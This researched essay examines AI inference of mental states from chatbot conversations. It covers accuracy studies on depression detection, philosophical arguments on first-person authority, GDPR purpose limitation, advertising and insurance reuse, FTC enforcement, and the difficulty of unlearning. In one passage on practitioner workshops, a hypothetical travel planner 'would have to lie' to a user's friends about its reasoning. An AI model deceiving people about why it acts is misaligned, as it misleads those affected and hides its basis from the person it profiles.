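Suppose the woman with the sick-leave note presses "This is wrong" beside the entry about work pressure and explains that she had already finished the handoff and felt fine about sending it. The reviewer now has her explanation and a score of 78%. The GDPR sets a deadline for the reviewer but no rule for deciding between them. Which one should count depends partly on how often such inferences are right, and partly on whether people have special standing to say what they themselves think and feel, which philosophers call first-person authority.

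### How accurate are the inferences?

Most accuracy figures come from comparing a system's output with people's answers to a questionnaire. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, compared the traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts with 1,000 adults' answers to a 100-question personality test. The average correlation was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, someone the model puts in the upper half on a trait has about a 59% chance of being there by their own answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

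Both models gave nearly the same scores each time the researchers repeated the question, but they rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves.

Friends did no better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had rated them on a short questionnaire, and those ratings correlated with the self-ratings at 0.30. Peters and Matz used models from March 2023, posts from 2007 to 2012 and a simple prompt, and describe their approach as a way to establish a lower bound. A 2026 model with years of chat to read would probably do better.

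For faces, the main evidence is a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. Horiuchi summarises it as finding that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion without the context. For anger, reliability would mean that angry people usually scowl, and specificity would mean that people seldom scowl unless they are angry. A camera can detect scowls very accurately and still detect anger poorly, because some angry people keep a straight face and some people scowl when they concentrate.

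Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (*Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, 2024) followed 183 students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. The students' phones recorded their location, screen use, calls and texts, and they regularly took a validated depression test. The researchers trained models on the first 70% of each student's scores and predicted the rest. A single model for all the students explained less than 5% of the variation in severity, while separate models for each student explained between 37% and 66%, depending on how much the researchers smoothed the scores.

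A large part of that improvement came from knowing each student's usual level of depression. In the phone data, spreading time over more places also went with worse mood in some students and better mood in others. So phone data provide little information about a stranger, and a personal model becomes useful only after the person has taken the test many times.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) uses 187,093 conversations from 766 people, 195 of whom reported at least moderate depressive symptoms. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.591, which means that, given one random person with symptoms and one without, it would score the person with symptoms higher about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Of the people the model flagged, 34% had the symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and it missed about half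 of those who had them. Sehgal and colleagues call this insufficient for screening. However, their model counted types of words, and a language model that read the conversations might find more.

Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, did use a language model, and their results were much better. They work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. Users filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, before their first conversation, and the researchers trained the model to predict that score from the first week of chat. On 422 new users, its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.67, were off by about four points on average and had an AUROC of 0.88. The model caught 92% of users at or above the usual cut-off for depression, but it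 also flagged 36% of those below it.

People open Ash to talk about how they feel, so the model was probably relying more on users' descriptions of their symptoms than on inference from other things. It also put 28 of the 29 users whose answers showed minimal symptoms in too high a band. Four in five of Ash's users in the study were above the cut-off, and the model tended to rate users as if all of them were.

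### A flag and then a denial

A general chatbot has a very different mix of users. Suppose a company screens 10,000 of them, 500 of whom are depressed, with a system that catches 80% of the depressed users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 400 people correctly and 950 wrongly, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. With the Ash model's published error rates, it would flag 460 people correctly and 3,420 wrongly, although the developers could raise the threshold for a population in which fewer people are depressed.

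Now suppose the company asks the 1,350 flagged users whether they are depressed. Perhaps 40% of those who are depressed will say no, as will perhaps 90% of those who are not. The users who say no are then 160 depressed people and 855 others, so a user who says no has about a 16% chance of being depressed, down from 30% before answering. A user who says yes has a 72% chance.

A denial is therefore informative even if two in five depressed people falsely deny being depressed. The system would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of users who are not depressed, instead of 10%, and still catch 80% of those who are, to be right more often than the person in these disputes. This assumes that the system's mistakes and the person's are unrelated. If people who hide their depression when asked also hide it in their chats, a disputed flag is less likely to be correct. Still, the 16% chance that a disputed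 flag is correct is about three times the rate of depression among all users, so the flag is informative too.

### The case for letting the person decide

A person can learn about her own mind as others do, by watching her behaviour or looking in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes another way, which most people assume only she can use. Some writers conclude that her account of what she thinks and feels should be final.

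Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, defends this for emotions under the name "affective sovereignty". An earlier paper by Kim based the idea on ethics, arguing that the person remains the final arbiter "even when predictive insight is strong". Inoshita wants to derive it from the limits of measurement. Developers usually train and test emotion AI on examples labelled by human annotators, who sometimes disagree. Adding annotators removes some of the disagreement, but some remains because the example itself is ambiguous.

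A few annotators cannot show how much readers would disagree about a remark. Suppose readers would split evenly over whether "Fine, I'll send it tonight" expresses resentment. Three annotators will all agree by chance one time in four, and the dataset will then record the remark as clear. A system can therefore assign high confidence to one reading of a remark whose meaning is open. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer to a question the system cannot settle. The person also has context that outsiders lack, so her account should be the authoritative one.

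The measurement argument shows that annotators can't settle what a remark means, but it doesn't show that the person who made it can. Whether she can depends on her access to the context, which is good for a remark she made this morning and worse for one she has forgotten. Inoshita also allows that a system may have some limited authority where little ambiguity remains.

Another argument does not depend on accuracy. The philosopher Jane Heal, discussing Richard Moran's work, describes a person who can diagnose her own mental states as reliably as a good psychoanalyst. This person would report them correctly, but much as she might report someone else's, because she need not endorse them. On Moran's view, people's ordinary authority about their own minds is therefore not a matter of observing themselves well. If the woman says that her health matters more to her than her client does, she is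 partly making up her mind, and a profile that predicts otherwise does not prove her wrong. The argument is strong for values and intentions but weaker for moods, since people do not decide to feel under pressure.

### The case for a strong presumption

A more modest view treats the person's word as strong evidence that others can sometimes defeat. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes first-person authority as a matter of being owed special deference about one's current mental states. Doyle, in *There's Something About Authority*, proposes that when someone says she is in a current conscious mental state, we should presume she is right, and anyone who wants to defeat that presumption must be able to explain how she came to be mistaken.

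A score of 78% provides no such explanation. If the woman had told the chatbot the same evening that she was terrified of losing the client, the company could at least suggest that she has since forgotten how she felt. Doyle's rule also applies only to current states, so it would not directly cover her memory of last month, and it does not cover traits, disorders or forecasts at all.

Barz's *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* replies that neither Doyle nor Winokur has found a specification of first-person authority that is both correct and philosophically significant. This objection matters less to a legislator, who can adopt a presumption and write exceptions to it. *Calibrating Introspection* supports a similar middle course, arguing that people know things about their own minds by introspection and that a sensible view is only moderately sceptical.

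### The case that a system may know better

Psychologists have repeatedly found people confabulating, or sincerely giving explanations that have little to do with what actually influenced them. In choice-blindness experiments, people choose which of two photographed faces they find more attractive, the researcher secretly hands them the other photograph, and many then explain why they preferred the face they had not chosen. Drawing on research of this kind, Vogel (2024) suggests in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that people understand themselves through the same mechanisms they use to understand others.

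According to *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Krista Lawlor argues that people's statements about their own minds lack authority because they are less accurate than other people's judgements and don't match how they later behave. If she is right, a system with two years of someone's messages could sometimes be a better judge of that person's mind than they are.

Most of this evidence concerns why people chose something or hold an attitude. It would justify doubting the woman's explanation of why she offered to send the handoff, but it gives much less reason to doubt her account of whether she felt under pressure. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* cites a survey by Eric Schwitzgebel suggesting that people can be wrong even about the intensity and character of their current experience.

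People also have reasons to misreport feelings they know about. Balliu and colleagues note that stigma keeps people from volunteering that they are depressed, and an employee has reason to tell her employer that she is coping. Others answer carelessly. In the Ash study, 7.1% of users gave the same answer to every question on the PHQ-9, which is suspicious but could be honest.

### Testing against self-reports and then overruling them

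Developers of depression models usually find out who is depressed by asking people. Tieleman and colleagues trained their model on 3,111 users' own answers, supplemented by scores that AI models had estimated for other users, and measured its accuracy against more users' answers. They then used another language model to look for conversations that contradicted the questionnaire answers. It found direct contradictions in 10.1% of all cases, and in a third of cases where users had reported minimal symptoms. The researchers interpret this as noise in the self-reports. But the second model could equally have overinterpreted the chats, since the depression model also overestimated most for users who reported minimal symptoms. Both models used the same conversations, so their agreement is weak evidence against the user's account.

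A model trained on people's own questionnaire answers may still be closer to the truth than one careless answer, because it can learn the general pattern from thousands of questionnaires if the mistakes in them are random. But it cannot learn to correct a bias that runs through all its training data. If men generally understate their symptoms, a model trained on men's answers will understate them too.

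To show that a system is more accurate than people's own accounts, a developer would have to compare both with an independent measure in cases where they disagree. A clinical interview is the obvious choice, but it also relies on what the patient says, and Balliu and colleagues report that agreement between clinicians rarely exceeds 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Later events, such as a long sick leave, are more independent but have many causes.

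Peters and Matz also had friends' assessments of some users. On conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends more than either agreed with the users themselves. Perhaps people overrate how organised they are. Peters and Matz raise another possibility, that the models and the friends share the same stereotypes.

### The wrong of not being believed

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, which wrongs a speaker as a knower when prejudice leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. An institution that trusts a score over a person can produce the same result without a prejudiced listener if the score is less accurate for some groups. Tieleman and colleagues report that in earlier work by Rai and colleagues, a model trained on White people's Facebook posts predicted depression with a correlation of 0.39 in White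 users and 0.13 in Black users. Anyone who used that model to overrule people would wrongly disbelieve Black users more often.

A mental health label can also make the person who disputes it less credible. Once a manager has read that an employee may be depressed, the employee's denial can look like a symptom.

Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, happens when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Power to Define Mental States*, an Emory University thesis, makes the related argument that when a device labels brain activity as "distracted", it applies a judgement that engineers built into it, and that this label can change how people understand themselves. A child whose headband labels her distracted every day may start to describe herself that way. Her self-reports would then agree with the device, and the maker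 could cite them as proof of its accuracy.

### What practitioners said

Wang and colleagues discussed these problems with 26 American practitioners who build AI products. In each of 13 two-hour sessions, an engineer and a designer redesigned an AI system that had misread someone. In one of the six scenarios, a tired man jokes to his companion chatbot, "Kill me now!!", and the chatbot calls the emergency services.

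Several participants doubted that such systems could ever infer mental states accurately. One pointed out that some people shout when they are angry and others go quiet. A pair worked on a scenario in which a mother yells after her son breaks her favourite china. They noted that she could be upset about the china and angry with herself at the same time, so one label might not be enough. Most participants therefore designed systems that make suggestions or ask for confirmation instead of acting directly. One pair's cooking robot chimes and waits to be asked for help.

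But they also wanted much more data to improve the inferences, including health records, private messages and cameras in the home. A system also cannot always disclose what it has inferred. One pair designed a travel planner that used a woman's medical information to work out why she was reluctant to join her friends' trip. The designer then realised that the planner could not explain its new suggestions to the group without revealing her condition, and said that it "would have to lie". A false reason would hide her condition from her friends, but if the planner also gave that reason to her, she could not dispute the real one.

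These designs were speculative, and the researchers had told participants to ignore real-world constraints. Participants also said their own products mostly work from what users explicitly provide.

### Who has to prove what

Article 16 of the GDPR does not assign the burden of proof, although since the Deldits ruling a company may ask a person only for evidence it can reasonably require. Each view of first-person authority would assign the burden differently.

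If the person's account decides the matter, nobody has to prove anything. If the woman says she felt no pressure, the company removes the entry. This rule is harder to accept when someone could gain from a false statement, as when a pilot denies having panic attacks in order to keep flying. The airline should not treat the pilot's word as final or rely on a score from the pilot's chats. It can arrange a medical examination instead.

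Under a presumption like Doyle's, the woman's account stands unless the company can explain specifically how she came to be wrong about herself. To do that, the company would need to know which messages, prompt and model produced the entry, so Horiuchi's record-keeping duty would matter.

If a system may know better than the woman what she feels, the company still has to show that its own system does. It would need evidence that the system is accurate for people like her who reject its conclusions, measured against something other than self-reports. In the screening example, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of people who were not depressed, but the Ash model flagged 36% of users below the cut-off. So for feelings, even the view least favourable to the woman currently leaves the burden of proof with the company.

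The views differ more over illness. On the first view, a flagged user's word decides, so if she says she isn't depressed, the company should drop the matter. On the other two, a 16% chance of depression could justify a response, as long as she can ignore it. The company could offer her a helpline number and the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, and delete the flag. Her answers would be worth more than the score from her chats, which is only an estimate of those answers.

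## What else may the profile be used for?

The better of the two consent notices promised to use the woman's stress notes only to adjust the tone of replies. A company that holds such notes will probably find other uses for them. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR requires the company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing about machine learning, point out that the GDPR allows a change of purpose under narrow conditions.

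When a company infers a profile from someone's data, the purpose for which it uses the data can change more than once. The woman wrote her messages to get a note edited. Drawing conclusions about her from them is a second purpose, unless the company announced it when it collected the messages. Using those conclusions to choose her advertisements is a third, and the company needs a justification for each change.

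### The compatibility test

An organisation can justify a new purpose by getting the person's consent, by relying on an EU or national law that specifically permits the new use, or by showing that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. For compatibility, Article 6(4) lists five factors, reproduced in CNPD's *Further processing of personal data*:

1. The link between the two purposes. Adjusting a reply and testing whether the adjustment works are closely linked. Adjusting a reply and pricing an insurance policy are not.
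2. The context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. Someone who confides in a chatbot expects less exposure than someone who posts in public.
3. The nature of the data, especially whether they are special-category data such as health.
4. The possible consequences for the person.
5. Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

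The list is open-ended and does not assign weights to the factors. The organisation does the assessment itself, although a regulator or court can later reject it.

The CJEU considered the test in *Case C-77/21* (2022), about the Hungarian internet provider Digi. After a server fault, Digi had copied customer data into a second database to run tests, and it kept the copy long after the fault was fixed. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the court held that purpose limitation does not rule out a copy made for testing and correcting errors if that use passes the five-factor test, and it saw a specific link between the tests and the original purpose. But the separate storage limitation rule barred Digi from keeping the copy longer than the tests required. A company with a compatible purpose therefore still has to delete the data once it has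 achieved that purpose.

A company that collected the data on consent generally can't use the compatibility test. Article 6(4) doesn't say this explicitly, but the EDPB reached this conclusion in its guidelines on connected cars, for data that under EU law companies may read from a device only with the owner's consent. It reasoned that consent must be specific, and that companies would circumvent this requirement if they could add purposes by judging them compatible. The same reasoning fits the stress notes. The woman agreed to one use and could have refused others, and her choice would mean little if the company could decide for her that advertising was compatible. The EDPB's general guidelines on consent leave a little room for new uses without fresh consent, since they tell a company to ask again unless another legal ground better reflects the situation.

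This gives the most sensitive entries the strongest protection. Using an entry about depression usually requires explicit consent, so using it for a new purpose usually does too.

### The research exception

The GDPR presumes that further processing for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so a researcher does not have to weigh the five compatibility factors. In draft guidelines from April, the EDPB (2026) lists six signs of genuine research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, independent researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project counts as research if it has all six, but if some are missing, the researchers must justify calling it research.

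A project with commercial motives can still count as research. In one of the draft's examples, a start-up that may profit from its work studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results, and this is research. In another, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing, which is not. A chatbot company that openly studied whether chats reveal depression, with outside researchers, could resemble the start-up, but it would resemble the retailer if it studied which moods keep people chatting and told nobody.

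The presumption settles only the question of purpose. As DLA Piper (2026) stresses, the organisation still needs a lawful basis for the research, and consent to notes about tone doesn't provide one. The full test applies when a company wants to use research data for something other than research, so it cannot avoid the test by passing a profile through a study before using it for marketing.

Using data for research can also weaken the person's other rights. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the guidelines, explains that an organisation may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research, although it must interpret this exception narrowly. The woman might then be unable to have the entry erased, which is her strongest remedy against it.

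### Four reuses of the sick-leave entry

The entry as it stands reveals an illness, so the company should have obtained explicit consent to record it, and each of the four reuses below would need new consent. The test matters if the entry leaves out "While Sick" and the company recorded it on the basis of its legitimate interests.

Using that entry to improve the chatbot's answers is the easiest reuse to defend. If she later asks for help planning her week, the company could use it to suggest a lighter schedule. Her relationship with the company is the same, the new purpose is close to the original one, and she might expect this use. Reuse is harder to defend when the entry changes the substance of the advice. If she asks whether to apply for a promotion and the chatbot discourages her because of a year-old guess, without telling her why, the consequences could be serious.

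Advertising has little to do with editing a note. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU said that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without consent, and this reasoning applies at least as strongly to a chatbot user. An advertiser could also use the entry to reach her when she is tired. The company could withhold her name from the advertiser, but she would still see the same ads. The reuse probably fails the test, and even if it passed, she could stop it by objecting. UNESCO's recommendation also asks for consent here.

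Whether the company may train a new model on the entry is less clear. Improving the chatbot is somewhat related to running it, and one more sentence in a training set may have no visible effect on her. But the company would have to rely on its legitimate interests, which would have to outweigh hers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since November, also require that the interest be lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time, and that the company have no less intrusive way of achieving it just as effectively. A company that could learn the same thing from paid volunteers would fail the last condition.

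Selling the profile to an insurer fails almost every factor. The purposes are unrelated, the insurer is outside the relationship in which she wrote the note, and she could pay more for cover or lose it. Safeguards don't help much, because an insurer needs to know who she is to price her policy.

An insurer building a pricing model doesn't need to know who the people in its data are, so it could buy thousands of coded profiles. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council's negotiating position on the GDPR contains a new Article 25a, under which coded data are not personal data in the hands of a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The data become personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who can. The chatbot company would still be processing personal data when it sold the profiles, but under that article the insurer might have no obligations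 to those users.

### What Meta and OpenAI say they do

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. Meta gave the example of a person who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Users elsewhere could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could not refuse this use of their conversations while continuing to use the assistant.

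Meta also said that it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. That list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR and, like Article 9, it omits loneliness, stress at work and a short attention span. Meta also has to recognise that a conversation is about health to exclude it, and a conversation about sleep or diet might or might not be classified that way.

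In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said it matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. It said advertisers would receive only totals such as views and clicks, and would not see chats or memories. It also said it would not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, and that users could turn personalisation off.

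Both companies therefore say that they keep the profile and that advertisers pay to reach people who fit it. This protects users from an insurer or employer who wants to read their profiles. It protects them less against targeting, and some information can still get out. If a company that sells burnout coaching pays to reach people who write about exhaustion, it learns something about everyone who clicks through and gives a name. Users cannot check the companies' statements from their own screens.

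### US enforcement over mental-health data

American regulators have acted against this kind of reuse, mostly by holding companies to their own promises. In the best-known case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, alleged that the online therapy service BetterHelp promised to keep people's health information private, then gave their email addresses, IP addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In one instance, Facebook received the email addresses of former clients so that it could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements.

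BetterHelp settled in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising, made it tell the recipients to delete the data they had received, and required it to pay $7.8 million. In 2024 the FTC began sending that money to about 800,000 customers, less than $10 each.

Two more orders followed in 2024, against the online mental health company Cerebral and the alcohol treatment service Monument. The FTC alleged that sharing health data without people's express consent was unfair as well as deceptive. Still, broken promises were central to these cases, and a company that discloses the reuse in its privacy policy is harder to prosecute. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and ordered seven companies that run companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain among other things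 how they use or share what people say in conversations.

Some states have laws that don't depend on a promise. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to share this information and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. If the woman lived in Seattle, the company could not sell the sick-leave entry to an insurer without her signature.

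California has enforced purpose limitation directly. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website that had sent advertisers the titles of articles people read, including titles that suggested a recent diagnosis. The attorney general alleged that readers would not expect this use. The case resembles inference from chats because the articles people read could suggest an illness they had never told Healthline about.

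### The Character.AI sale

A bankrupt company has a strong reason to sell its data, because it owes money and may have little else of value. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

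In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and the FTC sued. Congress later added a rule to US bankruptcy law. If a company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal information, the company may sell that information only in line with the policy, or after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. Many privacy policies already allow a transfer when the business changes hands, and in those cases the rule adds no protection.

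Under the GDPR's five factors, a buyer who runs the same service for the same users has a much better case for using the chats than one who wants them for something else. The buyer's purpose is closely linked to the original one, and people can still talk to their characters. But the consequences for users depend on what the buyer does next. It could build new profiles from the chats, whether or not Character.AI ever made any. Someone who told a character about suicidal thoughts in 2024 would not have chosen the buyer or the model it uses to analyze that conversation in 2027.

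Excluding minors also depends on knowing which users are minors. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it had built a model to estimate users' ages, for use alongside outside age checks. If it relies on those estimates, a 16-year-old whom the model mistakes for an adult will have their chats transferred, and may never have been shown the inference that caused it.

### What deletion means once a model has learned from a profile

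OpenAI has stated on its help pages that it may train its models on people's chats and saved memories unless they turn this off. Suppose the company behind the woman's chatbot trained its models on her entry, and she then asked the company to delete everything.

A trained model has no separate record of a person that can be deleted like a profile entry. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, for each example, so each weight reflects many people's data. Even so, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which had appeared in only one training document. The EDPB therefore said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the model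 itself.

The certain way to remove her data is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. To reduce the expense, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one person's entry means retraining on 5% of the data. However, each model learns from less data, and developers of large language models don't generally work this way.

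Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested several of them by teaching a model facts about 200 invented authors and then trying to make it forget some. None of these methods worked well.

A developer can instead limit in advance how much any one person affects the model. Differential privacy, the standard definition, requires that for every possible outcome of training,

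*P*(outcome with her data) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(outcome without her data).

If ε is 0.1, her data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so little of its influence is left to delete. Such strong protection reduces accuracy, so experiments with language models have often used values such as 8. At 8, the limit rises to almost 3,000 times as likely, which guarantees very little, although the actual leakage may be much smaller.

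CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about the law, that erasure has to be part of a model's design because it works badly as a remedy afterwards. The project received support or input from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others. Companies like these have an interest in less demanding erasure duties, but the technical point about the difficulty of erasing data afterwards still holds.

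Perfect erasure would remove whatever the model had retained from her entry, but the model could still infer from her next message that she feels under pressure. It may have learned from thousands of similar notes that people who offer to work while ill often feel this way, and it would have learned this without her entry.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the model as well. Cambridge Analytica had used data from a Facebook personality quiz to predict voters' personalities, and in 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The company was already bankrupt, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

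### Purpose limitation for models

Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law should regulate trained models as well as data. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and later work, they propose requiring anyone who trains a model to define its purpose and use it only for that purpose. The restriction would apply even if the training data were anonymous and so normally outside the GDPR's protection.

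The concern is that a model trained for a good purpose may be reused for a bad one. Patients might give a hospital recordings of their voices to help researchers detect depression earlier. The finished model could then pass to an insurer that scores customers or an employer that screens job applicants. The patients agreed to help other patients, and the people harmed by the reuse were never in the training data. Individual rights to erasure and objection don't address this problem well.

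The GDPR already gives those customers some protection. An insurer that runs a depression model on a customer's voice is processing health data about that customer and needs an exception under Article 9. Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use also takes on a provider's duties, though this rule doesn't forbid the reuse. The proposal would let an authority block the transfer before the insurer had scored anyone, so customers wouldn't have to discover the score first.

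The proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers could state a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing. It would also be hard to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. It works best for narrow models such as the one Slingshot AI trained to estimate depression from conversations with Ash. That model has a clear purpose, few companies hold it, and its value to an insurer is obvious.

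### The Council's position on AI training

EU legislators are moving towards explicitly allowing AI training on personal data. The Council's position of October 2026 would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR. According to Cornelißen, it would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, without consent. Many companies already train AI on this basis, but whether that is legal is disputed. The Council would also require safeguards and a right to object under Article 21 for all such processing, whatever its legal basis.

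The Council treats sensitive data more strictly. A company could not collect health data on purpose, and its training set could contain them only as an incidental residue. It would have to delete any it found or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

An entry that the company itself labelled as a sign of depression is hardly incidental, so this exception should not cover training on such profiles. It is less clear whether the exception covers raw chats. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a May draft in which the exception expressly excluded data from prompts, the messages people type to AI. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports the same exclusion. If the final law keeps it, a company could not treat the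 fever in the woman's note as incidental.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights whenever companies used AI. The rule would cover people who were never customers and chats from decades ago, and noyb considers the added safeguards empty because those duties apply anyway. Some Council members also objected. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed a rule for one particular technology.

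Supporters want legal certainty. CERRE welcomes the explicit legal ground because doubt about it has held back European developers, though it criticises the lack of a definition of "operation". Aura Salla, who leads for the centre-right in the European Parliament's negotiations, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Her co-negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, says there can be no compromises on data protection. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed the change and 20% supported it.

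Noyb seems to overstate its case on one point, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against the person's if the new article refers to legitimate interests under Article 6, as Cornelißen describes. The safeguards would also add some protection, since Article 21 doesn't currently apply to processing based on a contract and the Council would extend it to AI processing on any basis. But noyb is right that naming AI development as a legitimate interest in law would make it harder for the person's interests to prevail. "Operation" may matter more than training, since it could cover a chatbot that infers ordinary moods while it runs.

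Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The Commission originally proposed an unconditional right to object. The right in Article 21 is weaker because the company can try to override the woman's objection. She would also have to object before the training run, so the company would need to tell her about it in time.

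## Do people understand and use these protections?

A consent notice protects people only if they read it and understand what they are agreeing to. To use a right of access or objection, they must suspect that a profile of them exists and ask about it. Researchers have tested whether chatbot users take several of these steps, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

### How 18 people reacted to their own profiles

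Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, the tool behind the sick-leave example, to study how people react to such entries about themselves. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each spent about 15 minutes browsing what the tool had inferred from their own chats. In each of the six categories, they picked the inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. This gave 12 inferences per person, except for one participant for whom the tool had found only one relationship inference, and 215 in all. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, usefulness and comfort, then discussed the inferences in an interview.

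Most reactions were positive. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences accurate, and their comfort averaged 3.97. On a mood questionnaire afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "upset" averaged 1.67. Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. The 12 inferences that people found intrusive but not surprising averaged 3.17 for comfort, while the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. When one participant read that she might be socially isolated, she said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the system to reach it from her earlier chats. A notice that names the kind of inference in advance might help even people who would have agreed anyway.

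People did not want the system to know everything it inferred correctly. They thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

### Correction or restriction

Another 22 of the 215 inferences (10.2%) both misrepresented people and made them uncomfortable. In one case, the tool inferred a habit from a single request. People wanted inferences like these corrected or withdrawn.

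Fifteen accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable. One drew on legal records and touched on a participant's gender identity, and others exposed someone's unpublished research. For these inferences, participants talked about restriction, which would let the system keep an inference but not use it for other purposes or share it. Some also wanted inferences that were useful for only one task to expire when the task ended.

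So a right to correct errors would not have helped with 15 of these 37 uncomfortable inferences. For those, people would have to rely on consent, objection and the limits on using data for new purposes.

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with three uses of each inference. The averages, out of 5, were:

| Type of inference | AI platform, to improve chats | Advertisers, to target ads | Third-party tools, to act for the user |
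|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

People reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. The nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns still averaged 3.56 for the platform. But one participant found advertisements less creepy than a chatbot that changes how it talks to you. The better of the two consent notices promised to use stress notes only to adjust the chatbot's tone, which is the kind of use this participant found creepier.

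*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a US survey experiment, found that consent and anonymity affected whether people thought it appropriate to share chatbot data, while the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. This seems to contradict these results, but the two studies may be compatible. In the Reflective Layer study, people gave advertisers and third-party tools the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences. They distinguished between the platform and everyone else, and people may object to sharing with any outsider.

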